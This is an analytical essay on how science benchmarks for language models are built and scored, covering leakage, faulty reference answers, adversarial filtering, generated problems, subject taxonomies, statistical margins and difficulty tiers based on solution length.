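GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem with web access. Without web access, it missed three more problems and wrongly labelled two of those unsolvable. With one attempt per problem, a difference of three could be chance, and GLM did better without the web. Many of the problems rely on formulas that a human would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A model can therefore still recall the method for solving a new question, even though it cannot recall the answer.

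Some contributors had used AI tools to help with their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out leakage. One solution appeared in print after the experiments. The researchers have also published all the problems, so future models may be trained on them. An expert benchmark is least affected by leakage in its first few months, unless the organisers keep some problems private.

Some of the experts' reference answers were wrong. The researchers first thought that Astra had failed several more problems, but when they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. An automated analysis after the final runs also found two problems that left a convention unspecified, and the researchers now accept the alternative answers they observed. These checks improved the benchmark. However, if experts review a solution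 only when a strong model disagrees with it, they will miss any error that the model shares, so Astra's score could be slightly too high.

### Keeping only what models fail

Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for the hardest problems they could think of, but did not discard problems that an agent could solve. They wanted the set to represent the calculations physicists actually do. Many designers instead use *adversarial filtering*, in which they run current models on candidate questions and keep those the models get wrong. PhysUniBench, for example, took its multiple-choice questions from problems that one model had failed 16 times in a row.

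Filtering makes a benchmark harder at little cost, but it also concentrates faulty items. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to fail, and the item will stay in the set. Suppose a share f of the candidates is faulty, the model always appears to fail those, and it solves a share a of the sound ones. After filtering, the faulty share is

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

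If 5% of the candidates are faulty, the result depends heavily on how good the model is:

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Faulty share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |

The same pool of candidate questions would produce a usable benchmark with a mediocre model but a mostly faulty one with an excellent model. Ambiguous questions and grader errors accumulate in the same way.

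TheoPhysEval shows how this could happen. With web access, Astra's only real failure was a problem that asks for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, which no other agent solved either. The researchers say that its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt", and that they kept it because physicists also have to deal with imprecise data. If they had filtered the problems before correcting the reference solutions, keeping only those Astra failed, they would have been left with this problem and the ones with faulty reference solutions.

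Filtering also makes comparisons between models unfair. The model used as the filter scores zero on the remaining questions at first, and models with similar weaknesses will do badly too. A model that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will look much stronger. Using several unrelated models as filters reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

An unfiltered set can be too easy from the start. TheoPhysEval can measure little further progress by a model that already solves 49 of its 50 problems, though it still separates weaker models. Designers who need harder questions can filter first and then pay experts to check every remaining question. They should also keep a random sample of the unfiltered candidates, because only that sample will show how often a model solves ordinary problems of that kind.

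### Generating problems from formulas

Software can produce a new problem in seconds, most simply from a template. For the spring problem, the template would leave the resilience U and the stiffness E blank, and a short program would calculate the answer, √(2UE). With a resilience of 1.5 MPa and a stiffness of 110 GPa, the answer changes from 926 to 574 MPa. A model can still solve the problem if it knows the method, but not by repeating the textbook's answer from memory.

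*Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) extends this idea by having a language model change the story and the combination of formulas too. This turned 165 mechanics problems from an Indian physics textbook into 1,335 new ones. The new problems are intended as training data, but a benchmark designer could use the same method.

The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first lists the physical quantities in a textbook problem with sensible ranges for each, and suggests other settings for the same physics, such as a fishing reel instead of a pulley. It then selects three to five formulas from a library, writes a problem that needs them, and gives a value to every quantity except the one the solver must find. Each formula is a small Python function, and the model also writes a program that solves the problem using only these functions. The software accepts a problem if the program runs,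 returns a finite number and passes basic checks, such as that a time is positive. It rejects any problem with the same formulas and the same unknown as an earlier one. Each accepted problem took between 22 and 122 calls to the model.

These checks show that the program works, but not that it solves the problem in the text. Sharan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3, review samples for such errors. It judged more than 99% of the problems with two or three formulas valid, although about 12% of them included a quantity that the solver doesn't need. Among problems with four or more formulas, about 15% had a solution that did not lead to the quantity the question asked for. The problems that would be most useful for testing strong models were therefore the least reliable. Errors could also come from the formula library, which Gemini 2.5 Pro converted from a printed collection. A mistake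 in one function would make every answer based on it wrong without causing any program to fail.

Generation also added less variety than the system's name suggests. The researchers aimed for ten new problems from each original, but they got only about six when the original was about the centre of mass, apparently because the model ran out of distinct combinations.

### Generating questions from papers

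Research papers contain more recent and more varied material than textbooks. *SPARK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 370,000 papers from January 2024 to March 2026 to produce 234,000 questions, again for training. About 20,000 of them are in materials science and engineering, 15 times as many as in MatSciBench.

A language model reduces each paper to its main conclusion and the steps of evidence that support it. It uses this outline to write up to four questions about why an effect occurs, which explanation the evidence rules out, how quantities are related, or where a conclusion stops holding. Another model then answers each question without seeing the paper or the outline. Finally, a judge model compares each question and answer with the outline and discards pairs that are incoherent or unsupported. After the final check, 99.7% of the questions were free of a common fault, which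 is referring to a figure or assumption that only readers of the paper would know.

The answers are less reliable. In a random sample of 20,000 questions, a second strong model reached the same answer 93.3% of the time. The SPARK researchers also paid specialists in each discipline to work out answers to 300 questions, and the dataset agreed with them on 90.3%. That may be good enough for training data, but in a benchmark, a perfect model would score only about 90% if the specialists were right. The models also agreed with each other slightly more often than the dataset agreed with the specialists. Models that share some mistakes would produce such a gap, but this one is too small to prove much.

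Designers can check a smaller set of questions more thoroughly. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 theoretical physics problems built from research papers. In 63 of them, the solver derives a published result. In the other 43, the problem changes one of the paper's conditions, and the solver works out what follows. The team checks each reference solution against the paper or by separate calculation. A solver who sees only the problem statement then attempts it, and reviewers compare the attempt with the reference. A disagreement may come from a mistake by the solver, an unclear question or a faulty reference. Designers could use this kind of blind attempt with questions from any source. The researchers still warn that models may have seen the published results in training. The set also leans towards high-energy physics, which accounts for 59 of the 106 problems.

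### Generating questions from formal definitions

The third method generates questions from an *ontology* and doesn't rely on a language model for the answers. An ontology is a database that defines a field's concepts and their relations in formal logic, which lets a program called a reasoner work out what follows from the definitions. Vaidya and colleagues used an ontology of materials science to generate 2,491 multiple-choice questions.

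In this ontology, a grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. That definition becomes the correct answer. To make distractors, the software alters one part of it, for example "exactly two" to "exactly one" or "crystal" to "alloy crystal". The reasoner checks each altered version against the ontology. Language models turn the logic into readable English, write some of the questions and rate the results.

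The researchers describe the distractors as formally incorrect, but only 1.2% of those in the materials science set contradict the ontology. About 37% are true but less precise than the official answer, such as the statement that a grain boundary has *some* member that is a crystal of this kind. Another 61% are statements that the ontology doesn't imply. For instance, it doesn't imply that the two crystals are alloy crystals, though in an alloy they usually are. The questions ask for the best description, so the official answer is still defensible, but a model could lose marks for using facts about metals that the ontology leaves out.

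The check on wording was also limited. An expert gave 20 of the questions an average rating of 3.3 out of 5, while the judge model gave the same questions an average of 4.0. The two ratings of each question differed by 1.3 points on average. Vaidya and colleagues take this as support for using the judge as a filter, but a difference that large seems a better reason to have people check more of the questions.

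### Whether generated problems are too noisy

Zhang and colleagues justify their use of textbooks partly by criticising earlier materials science benchmarks for relying on questions written by language models, which they say introduces "unavoidable noises". The only benchmark they cite for this is Alampara and colleagues' MaCBench. The citation is a poor fit, because nothing in the published account of MaCBench's design suggests that a language model wrote the questions. Alampara and colleagues say that they avoided artificial question-and-answer tasks and modelled theirs on real scientific work, such as reading spectra and judging laboratory safety. They took some images from patents and made others themselves.

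The general concern is still reasonable, and the projects from 2026 provide better evidence for it. About a tenth of SPARK's answers disagree with experts, and the error rate in *Infinite Problem Generator* rises with the number of formulas. But "unavoidable" is too strong, because a blind attempt and an expert review would catch most of these errors, and textbook problems need expert review too.

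Two other weaknesses are harder to remove by checking items one at a time. Generated problems tend to have a uniform style, because they come from the same instructions and often the same model. A tested model can do well on 1,000 of them by handling a few patterns, so the set provides less evidence than its size suggests. The tested model may also share errors with the generator. If the generator misunderstands a law of physics, a related model with the same misunderstanding will get credit for it, while a better model will lose marks. Running a program, consulting the original paper or asking a person can reveal such errors where agreement between models cannot, as long as the check doesn't depend on the same model.

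The simplest kind of generation is probably the most useful for a benchmark like MatSciBench. Its designers could write short programs for the numerical problems that have worked solutions, have experts check each program once, and publish new numbers with each release. Problems that depend on a figure would mostly have to stay as they are, since changing the numbers would mean redrawing the figure. If a model then did clearly better on the original problems than on the new versions, the difference would directly estimate how much memorisation had raised its score, even for commercial models whose internals a leakage test cannot examine.

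## Dividing a science into fields

After collecting the items, designers usually sort them by subject. The list of subjects and the rules for assigning items to them form a *taxonomy*. Designers use it to check whether any part of the science has too few items, and testers use it to find a model's weaknesses and compare models within one field.

An overall score can hide large differences between fields. *SuperGPQA* (Du, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 26,529 graduate-level multiple-choice questions into 13 disciplines, 72 fields and 285 subfields. Two models in its original comparison had very different strengths:

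| Discipline | Questions | o3-mini (high effort) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| History | 674 | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Law | 656 | 45.7% | 60.2% |
| Sociology | 143 | 46.2% | 64.3% |
| Average over all questions | 26,529 | 55.2% | 48.2% |
| Average over all 13 disciplines | | 48.3% | 53.2% |

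Claude led in nine of the 13 disciplines, but o3-mini led in the three largest, which supply 77% of the questions. The better model therefore depends on whether the average gives equal weight to each discipline or to each question. If disciplines are weighted equally, one sociology question counts as much as 69 science questions. Neither average is right for every purpose, so designers should publish the field scores and let readers choose weights for their own work.

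### One label, a hierarchy or several labels

The simplest taxonomy gives each item one label. In *OmniMatBench* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted 3,171 materials science problems into 19 sub-fields of 98 to 231 items each. The scores are easy to interpret because no item counts twice, but single labels work well only if the sub-fields don't overlap. OmniMatBench has separate sub-fields for metallic materials, metallurgical engineering and welding technology, and a problem about welding steel could go in any of them. Another sub-field, "Materials Science and Engineering", has the same name as the whole discipline.

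A hierarchy such as SuperGPQA's lets testers use a broad group when a narrow one has too few items. But each item has only one place in the hierarchy, so a subject that draws on several sciences is split up. SuperGPQA has a materials science field with 289 questions, but it puts solid mechanics under mechanics, treats metallurgy as a separate field, and has subfields for polymer physics under both physics and chemistry. The spring problem would fit under either materials science or solid mechanics.

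A mistake near the top of a hierarchy affects everything below it. For MMSciBench, the set of Chinese school questions, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each question to a domain, a module and a chapter, and curriculum specialists checked the results. One published question asks which path a light beam takes through two glass prisms. Its chapter, Snell's law (the rule for how light bends between materials), and its module, "Light and Its Applications", are reasonable, but its domain is quantum mechanics, which the problem does not involve. The benchmark has no domain for optics, so the hierarchy is probably at fault, not the labelling of this one question. If so, a model's score in "quantum mechanics" partly measures school optics. Specialists who only checked whether each question was in the right chapter would not notice this.

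### MatSciBench's category code

MatSciBench allows several labels at once. Zhang and colleagues based its taxonomy on university curricula and textbooks, and divided materials science into six fields with 31 sub-fields:

| Position | Field | Sub-fields, in the order printed | Label of the spring problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Materials | metals, polymers, elastomers, semiconductors, ceramics, glasses, hybrids | metals |
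| 2 | Properties | mechanical, thermal, electrical, magnetic, optical | mechanical |
| 3 | Structures | composites, cellular, structural gradient, surface texture, micro/nano-structure | none |
| 4 | Fundamental mechanisms | atomic bonding, crystal structure, phase diagram, diffusion and kinetics | none |
| 5 | Processes | joining, shaping, finishing | none |
| 6 | Failure mechanisms | elastic, plastic, fracture, fatigue, creep, impact, corrosion | elastic |

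Each item has a six-digit code, with one digit for each field. The digit identifies a sub-field, or is 0 if the field is not relevant. This suits a discipline in which a single problem often concerns a material, one of its properties and the way it fails. But the code allows only one sub-field per field, so a problem about bonding a metal to a ceramic must be coded under just one of the two materials or as a hybrid.

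The paper translates its sample code, 310001, into the same three labels as the spring problem's. The two 1s match the printed lists, where "mechanical" and "elastic" come first. The 3 stands for metals, but metals come first in the printed list of materials and elastomers come third. Either the dataset numbers the materials differently or the sample contains a mistake. Anyone who decoded the labels from the printed list could report a score for metals as a score for elastomers. It helps to check such codes against a few items whose subject is obvious before using them.

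OmniMatBench has a similar problem. Its score table identifies the sub-fields only by number. Number 10 is metallurgical engineering in the table of item counts, and column 10 of the score table contains the best model's highest score. Yet Liu and colleagues describe metallurgical engineering as an area where models do badly, so the two tables seem to use different numbering.

The kaolinite problem shows how the labels work on a real item. The solver has to find the amounts of silica and mullite in the fired clay. Heating drives off the water and leaves one part alumina to two parts silica, so the mixture is 33.3% alumina. The solver finds this composition on a phase diagram, a chart of which substances are stable at each composition and temperature. This mixture lies between pure silica, which has no alumina, and mullite, which is 60% alumina. The share of silica is therefore (60 − 33.3)/60,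 or 44.5%, and the remaining 55.5% is mullite.

The item's labels are ceramics, thermal properties and micro/nano-structure, and the other three positions are empty. "Ceramics" is clearly right, and "micro/nano-structure" is defensible because the question asks what the fired material consists of. "Thermal" is doubtful, since the problem involves heating but no thermal property such as conductivity. The fourth position should contain "phase diagram", which is one of its options, because the solution depends on reading one. Firing is also a process, but the taxonomy has no sub-field for it. As a result, a model that misreads this phase diagram loses a mark under properties but not under fundamental mechanisms. One example is not enough to tell how common such errors are, but this is the item the researchers chose to print with all its labels.

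Zhang and colleagues found ten problems that fit none of the sub-fields and assigned them to mechanical properties. Ten problems will hardly change the mechanical properties score, but a separate "other" category would have kept unrelated problems out of it and shown where the taxonomy has gaps.

### What field scores can show

The percentages in the MatSciBench paper imply how many text-only items each field contains. For example, every score for the processes field is a multiple of 1/99, so that field must have 99 items. The counts for the six fields add up to 3,355, an average of about 3.3 labels for each of the 1,025 text-only items.

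A score p on n items has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.6% on the 99 process items, with a margin of error of 9.5 points either way, so its accuracy on problems of this kind could plausibly be anything from 54% to 73%. The margin is larger for the items with images. GPT-5's best field on those was also processes, at 59%, but that score comes from only 32 items and has a margin of 17 points.

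Gemini 2.5 Pro's six field scores ranged only from 74.5% to 78.7%, but this is weak evidence that it had no particular strengths or weaknesses, because most items count toward several scores. Of the 1,025 text-only items, 906 have a material label and 915 have a structure label, so at least 796 have both, and the scores for those two fields can't differ much.

Comparing the items that have a label with those that lack it is more informative. The last column of this table is calculated from the published scores and the item counts.

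| Field | Items with the label | Gemini 2.5 Pro on these | On all other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 906 | 77.2% | 79.0% |
| Properties | 694 | 74.5% | 83.4% |
| Structures | 915 | 78.7% | 66.4% |
| Fundamental mechanisms | 476 | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Processes | 99 | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| Failure mechanisms | 265 | 78.5% | 77.0% |

Gemini's scores now show two differences that were not visible in the original columns. It did 9 points worse on items with a property label than on the rest, a gap of over three standard errors that is unlikely to be chance even with six comparisons. It also did 12 points better on items with a structure label, but that difference is less certain because only 110 items lack the label.

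The other ten models in the main comparison also did worse on items with a property label, by 4 to 10 points, so these gaps aren't evidence of a weakness peculiar to Gemini. The items may be harder, or more of them may have faulty reference answers. A tester looking for one model's weaknesses should check whether its gap is larger than other models' gaps on the same items. A gap on one label may also be due to another label, for instance if items about properties tend to lack a structure label. Testers who have the result for every item can separate the labels' effects with a regression that includes all six.

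### How many items a field needs

Suppose a designer wants to know whether a model is better in one field than in another, and each field has n items that the other does not share. If its accuracy is around p in both, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(2p(1 − p)/n). By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time. This requires the real difference d to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

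n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d²

For a model with about 75% accuracy, detecting a 10-point difference takes 294 items in each field. Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many, or almost 1,200.

Comparing two models within one field takes fewer items because both answer the same questions, and only those they disagree on affect the result. If one model alone is right on 15% of the items and the other alone on 5%, about 150 items are enough to detect the 10-point difference. MatSciBench's processes field, with 99 text-only items, is too small for either comparison.

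Even a large benchmark has few questions per field when it is divided into many fields. SuperGPQA guarantees only 50 questions in each of its 285 subfields. At 60% accuracy, a score on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points. If a model were equally good at all 285 subfields and each had 50 questions, its best and worst scores would typically be about 40 points apart. The paper's appendix lists the top five models in every subfield, and in the smallest ones the order must be largely due to chance. Scores for whole disciplines are much more reliable, except in the smallest ones, such as sociology.

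The total number of items can also mislead if different kinds of question have different weights. An OmniMatBench score is the average of two figures, one for calculations and one for questions answered in words. The nanomaterials sub-field has 87 calculations but only 11 questions answered in words, so those 11 determine half of the sub-field's score. A model that happens to do well on two or three of them could appear to be especially good at nanomaterials.

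### Labels for the type of reasoning

Designers can also label items by what the solver has to do. *UGPhysics* (2025) labels its 5,520 undergraduate physics problems by both subject and skill. The subject labels cover three domains, 13 subjects and 59 topics. The skill labels are recalling knowledge, applying laws, deriving results mathematically, applying physics to practical situations, and "others".

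Results by skill are more useful to a developer than results by field. On the English version, o1-mini scored 48% in mechanics and thermodynamics, 44% in electromagnetism and 54% in modern physics. A developer can learn little from these scores about what to improve. When the researchers compared eight strong models by skill, all did well on recall and poorly on derivation, although this finding depends on GPT-4o having labelled the skills correctly.

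Skills are harder to label than subjects because most problems involve several. Shen and colleagues define six types of reasoning for PHYX, their set of physics questions with images:

- *physical model grounding*: choosing the laws and simplifications that fit the situation
- *spatial relations*: working with positions, angles and directions
- *multi-formula*: combining two or more formulas
- *implicit conditions*: using facts the text only implies, such as that a smooth surface has no friction
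- *numerical*: using advanced mathematics such as calculus
- *predictive*: calculating a system's future state

One item, labelled as physical model grounding and spatial relations, asks how high on a burning building the water from a fire hose will strike. But the solver must first calculate how long the water takes to reach the building and then put that time into a second formula, which fits the definition of multi-formula reasoning. Predictive reasoning also fits, since its definition gives the path of a projectile as an example. Another labeller could reasonably have chosen all four types. Physical model grounding is part of nearly every physics problem, so a score for it would be close to the overall score, like MatSciBench's score for structures.

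Labels can also describe a whole benchmark. Wang and colleagues classified each of 24 benchmarks as centred on knowledge or reasoning, according to what most of its items require. These labels may help someone choose between benchmarks, but they are too coarse to explain a model's errors on a single benchmark, because one that mostly tests recall can still contain many derivations.

Labels based on visible features of the problem are likely to be more consistent than labels for mental operations. A labeller can check whether the question supplies the formula, whether the solver has to read a value from a figure, and whether the solution requires a unit conversion. The spring problem would get "no" for the first two and "yes" for the third. These labels also correspond to particular failures, since a model that does badly only when the formula is missing probably has trouble recalling it.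 Designers often add a difficulty label, which needs its own rule.

### Building and testing a taxonomy

A designer can avoid most of these problems by testing the taxonomy on a sample before labelling the whole set:

1. Decide which comparisons to report, and calculate how many items each field needs. This usually limits the number of fields more than the subject matter does.
2. Draw up the fields from curricula and textbooks. Write a definition for each, with rules for borderline cases such as the welding of steel, and add an "other" category.
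3. Have two specialists independently label 100 to 200 items after reading both the question and the solution. The solution matters because the kaolinite question, for instance, never mentions a phase diagram.
4. Measure their agreement separately for each label, discuss the disagreements, rewrite the definitions and repeat the test on new items.
5. Label the remaining items. If a language model does this, compare its labels with the specialists' on a sample that played no part in writing its instructions.
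6. Collect more items for fields that are too small, or merge them with others.
7. Publish the meaning of every code with the data, and report the number of items and the margin of error beside each field score.

Simple percentage agreement is especially misleading for rare labels. Suppose two specialists each mark 10 of 100 items as being about processes, with only five items in common. They agree on 90 items, but 85 of those are items that neither marked. Of the 15 items that at least one specialist marked, they agree on only a third. Scott's pi, which Chandak and colleagues used for graders, measures agreement beyond chance. The agreement expected by chance here is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, so π is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

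Inconsistent labels also make real differences between fields harder to detect. If a fifth of the items in one field really belong to the comparison field, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8. Detecting it would then take about 460 items per field instead of 294, so rewriting a vague definition can be much less work than collecting more problems.

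## Sorting questions by the length of their solutions

Difficulty labels such as "easy" and "hard" let testers see whether a model fails only on hard problems or on easy ones too. They also help designers estimate how much of the benchmark will still be useful when models improve. Many designers base these labels on the length of the solution, assuming that problems with longer solutions are harder.

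Length can mean the number of steps in a worked solution (*solution length*) or the number of characters or tokens a model writes when it answers (*response length*). Response length depends on the model as well as the problem.

### Four ways to measure length

The most direct method is to count the steps in the reference solution. *PhysReason* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,200 physics problems from entrance examinations and competitions. It splits each solution into steps and records the theorem each step applies, the quantity it finds, the formula and the result. In one problem, a ball on a string swings down, hits an identical ball and sticks to it. The first step uses conservation of energy to find the height the ball fell from. The second uses Newton's second law to find the tension in the string, and the third uses conservation of momentum to find the speed after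 the collision. Solutions in the benchmark average 8.1 steps.

PhysReason sorts its problems into difficulty levels by the time students typically need and the theorems involved. The researchers then checked these levels against the step counts. Questions that mainly test knowledge averaged 3.3 steps, easy problems 5.0, medium problems 8.4 and hard problems 15.6. Each step applies a theorem, so the levels and step counts were bound to agree to some extent, but the steady rise is still reasonable evidence that problems with more steps take students longer.

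MatSciBench divides its problems into easy (50.7%), medium (29.1%) and hard (20.1%) by the length of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses to them. This method works even for the nearly 30% of problems that have no reference solution. But MatSciBench doesn't give the cut-offs, so other designers can't place a new problem in the same tiers.

A third method is to count the distinct formulas in the solution. Sharan and colleagues could automate this for their generated mechanics problems, because each solution is a program that calls formulas from a library. They class problems that average fewer than two formulas as easy, two to three as medium and more than three as hard. The number of formulas explains about 95% of the variation in the length of the solution programs, and they propose program length as a measure of difficulty. But the two measures are almost the same, since each formula call adds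 code to the program. The result doesn't show that solvers make more mistakes on problems with more formulas.

Finally, a language model can judge how much reasoning a problem needs. The SPARK researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to choose one of five levels for each question, according to the minimum reasoning required:

1. recalling a fact
2. putting given values into a known formula
3. making one non-trivial inference
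4. making a chain of inferences, or deciding between competing explanations
5. building a model from principles, combining several pieces of evidence, or working out where an approximation fails

The minimum length matters because a model can write three pages about a problem that needs one line. To check the labels, the specialists who answered 300 of SPARK's questions also rated the difficulty of those questions, without seeing the model's ratings. Their final labels agreed with the model's on 94.3% of the questions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the model put about 93% of SPARK's questions in the top two levels and the specialists put 87% of their sample there. Chance would produce about 82% agreement on whether a question belongs in those levels. The labels are used only to compare whole datasets, which seems wise.

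Two MatSciBench problems show how much the choice of method matters. One, in the easy tier, asks for the critical radius of an ice crystal that forms at −40 °C. The solver puts the surface energy, latent heat, melting point and temperature into one formula and gets 1.10 nm. The other, in the medium tier, gives a semiconductor's conductivity at 20 °C and 100 °C and asks for its band gap. The solver uses one formula to write an equation for each temperature, subtracts one equation from the other to eliminate an unknown constant, then rearranges and substitutes the numbers.

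Each solution uses one distinct formula, so counting formulas would put the two problems in the same tier. Both could also count as level 2 on SPARK's scale, although a strict rater might put the band gap problem at level 3. The solutions differ by a few lines of algebra, and even that difference depends on the solver, because someone who remembers the two-temperature version of the formula can skip the subtraction.

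### Why a longer solution could be harder

Suppose a solution has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability q, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = qⁿ

A model with q = 0.93 would solve 93% of one-step problems but only about 32% of problems with 15.6 steps. Small improvements in q matter much more for long problems. Raising q to 0.97 would add only four points to accuracy on one-step problems but would nearly double it on the long ones, to 62%.

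As a rough test, the table compares two models' PhysReason scores from early 2025 with the formula's predictions, using q = 0.93 for DeepSeek-R1 and q = 0.814 for GPT-4o. The value for GPT-4o is the one that makes the formula match the model's score on the knowledge questions.

| Level | Average steps | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93ⁿ | GPT-4o | 0.814ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.3 | 75.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
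| Easy | 5.0 | 65.1% | 69.6% | 33.9% | 35.7% |
| Medium | 8.4 | 54.8% | 54.4% | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Hard | 15.6 | 32.0% | 32.2% | 11.0% | 4.0% |

The formula comes within five points of R1's score at every level. For GPT-4o, it predicts much too steep a fall: 4% on hard problems, when the model actually scored 11%.

R1's close match is partly luck, because the formula predicts the chance of solving a whole problem, while the scores include partial credit. Most PhysReason problems have several parts, and a model gets credit for each part it answers correctly, weighted by the length of that part's solution. Suppose a 15.6-step problem has three equal parts, each depending on the one before. A model with q = 0.93 would get the first part right 69% of the time, the second 47% and the third 32%, for an average score of 49%. A model that scored 32% on such problems would have a q of about 0.885.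 R1's true success rate per step was therefore probably below 0.93, if a single rate describes it at all.

The fall from 75% to 32% also can't be attributed to the number of steps alone. Hard problems involve more theorems than easy ones, and their text is about twice as long. The researchers chose the levels partly by how long students take, so they would have put a problem with one very difficult step in a high level too.

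The formula treats all steps as equally risky, which is unrealistic for problems that depend on recall. Suppose a model remembers the right equation 75% of the time and then gets each routine step right 99% of the time. It would solve about 74% of problems with one routine step and 71% of problems with five. Length would hardly matter for such problems, because most of the risk is in remembering the equation.

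### How well MatSciBench's tiers work

If response length measures difficulty, models other than Claude 3.7 Sonnet should also do worse on the items that it answered at length. The next table shows the accuracy of all 11 models in the main comparison on the 508 easy, 304 medium and 213 hard text-only items. The first five are standard models and the other six are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last column gives the average response length in characters for easy, medium and hard items. These lengths come from a separate table in the paper, which reports lower accuracies and may include the items with images.

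| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 63.5% | 52.1% | 1,180 / 1,496 / 1,947 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.6% | 60.9% | 51.2% | 1,413 / 1,690 / 2,310 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0% | 68.8% | 58.7% | 1,382 / 1,786 / 2,300 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.1% | 59.2% | 41.3% | 1,713 / 2,316 / 2,816 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.7% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 2,157 / 2,626 / 3,096 |
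| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.3% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 3,209 / 3,593 / 4,331 |
| o4-mini | 79.1% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 400 / 467 / 505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.0% | 72.4% | 66.7% | 15,901 / 18,417 / 20,689 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 1,640 / 1,917 / 2,188 |
| GPT-5 | 71.1% | 63.5% | 52.1% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 53.6% | 41.3% | not given |

The tiers are informative, since every model did worse on hard items than on easy ones, and ten of the 11 got worse with each tier. Claude's response lengths define the tiers, so they don't count as evidence. But the other models' responses also grew longer from tier to tier, so the lengths reflect something about the problems and not just Claude's habits.

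The lengths are comparable only within a row. R1's responses are almost ten times as long as those of Qwen3-235B, which is also a reasoning model, and o4-mini's average fewer than 510 characters even on hard problems. The figures probably include R1's reasoning but only the final write-up of some other models.

o4-mini is the exception in accuracy, having done slightly better on hard items than on medium ones. MatSciBench suggests that this model's main difficulty may be domain knowledge rather than the length of the reasoning, but the reversal is weak evidence for that. The model solved 152 of 213 hard items and 208 of 304 medium ones, a difference of 2.9 points with a standard error of 4.1, so the difference could easily be chance.

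The researchers also list as a key finding that reasoning models are "insensitive to question difficulty", but their own results contradict this. The six reasoning models scored between 8 and 19 points lower on hard questions than on easy ones. R1's drop of 11 points is three standard errors, and even o4-mini's drop of 8 points is more than two. The reasoning models were less sensitive on average, dropping about 14 points compared with 23 for the standard models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each dropped about 19 points, slightly more than GPT-4.1, a standard model.

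It is also unclear why reasoning models lost less on average. They may cope better with long derivations. But the tiers come from a standard model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which may have written long answers partly because it was struggling. The problems with long answers would then tend to be harder for similar models than for models that work differently.

### Counting steps in short solutions

To validate the tiers, the researchers counted each solution's steps in three ways. One program looked for visible signs of a step, such as numbering, paragraph breaks and calculations. Another estimated the count from 100 sample solutions. In the third method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each solution and counted both the stated and the implied steps.

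Gemini's step counts had a mean of 2.4 and a median of 1. At least half the problems therefore take a single step, so step counts can't rank the easier half of the benchmark. MatSciBench's solutions are also much shorter than PhysReason's, whose easy level averages 5.0 steps, although the two teams may define a step differently. The "hard" labels on the two benchmarks are not comparable.

Compounding errors can't explain most of R1's failures on the short problems in MatSciBench's easy tier. A model with a 93% chance of getting each step right would solve 93% of one-step problems, but R1 solved only 78% of that tier. The other failures presumably come from misremembered formulas, misread questions and faulty reference answers.

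The researchers sorted the problems into difficulty levels by each of the three counts and describe the agreement as moderate. But some agreement would occur by chance. If two methods independently put 50.7% of items in one tier, 29.1% in another and 20.1% in the third, the share on which they agree would be

0.507² + 0.291² + 0.201² = 0.38

Scott's pi, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then low for all three pairs:

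| Methods compared | Agreement | Scott's π, if chance is 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Visible signs and Gemini | 57.1% | 0.31 |
| Visible signs and sample solutions | 47.9% | 0.16 |
| Sample solutions and Gemini | 44.2% | 0.10 |

These values are based on the assumption that every method divides the items in the same proportions as the published tiers. If the methods all put more items in one tier, chance agreement would be higher and π lower still. A more basic limitation is that the comparison measures only how well the step counters agree with each other, not whether any of them agrees with the tiers based on response length. The fall in accuracy across models is better evidence for those tiers.

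### Tests that control the number of steps

Science problems with longer solutions tend to differ from those with shorter ones in other ways too, so tests that control the number of steps are useful. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and asked them to find the correct output for a given input. They measured difficulty by counting the lines of code a reference program executed on that input. A larger input makes the solution longer without changing the method.

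The last column of the table shows what the compounding formula would predict if q were chosen to match GPT-5's score at Level 1.

| Level | Median lines executed | GPT-5 | Predicted by qⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,197 | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 30,683 | 48.3% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 183,628 | 27.8% | about 0% |

The number of steps predicts the order of difficulty very well. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, with an R² above 0.96 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 lost about 26 points for every tenfold increase in steps. But the compounding formula predicts that GPT-5 would fail almost everything at Levels 2 and 3.

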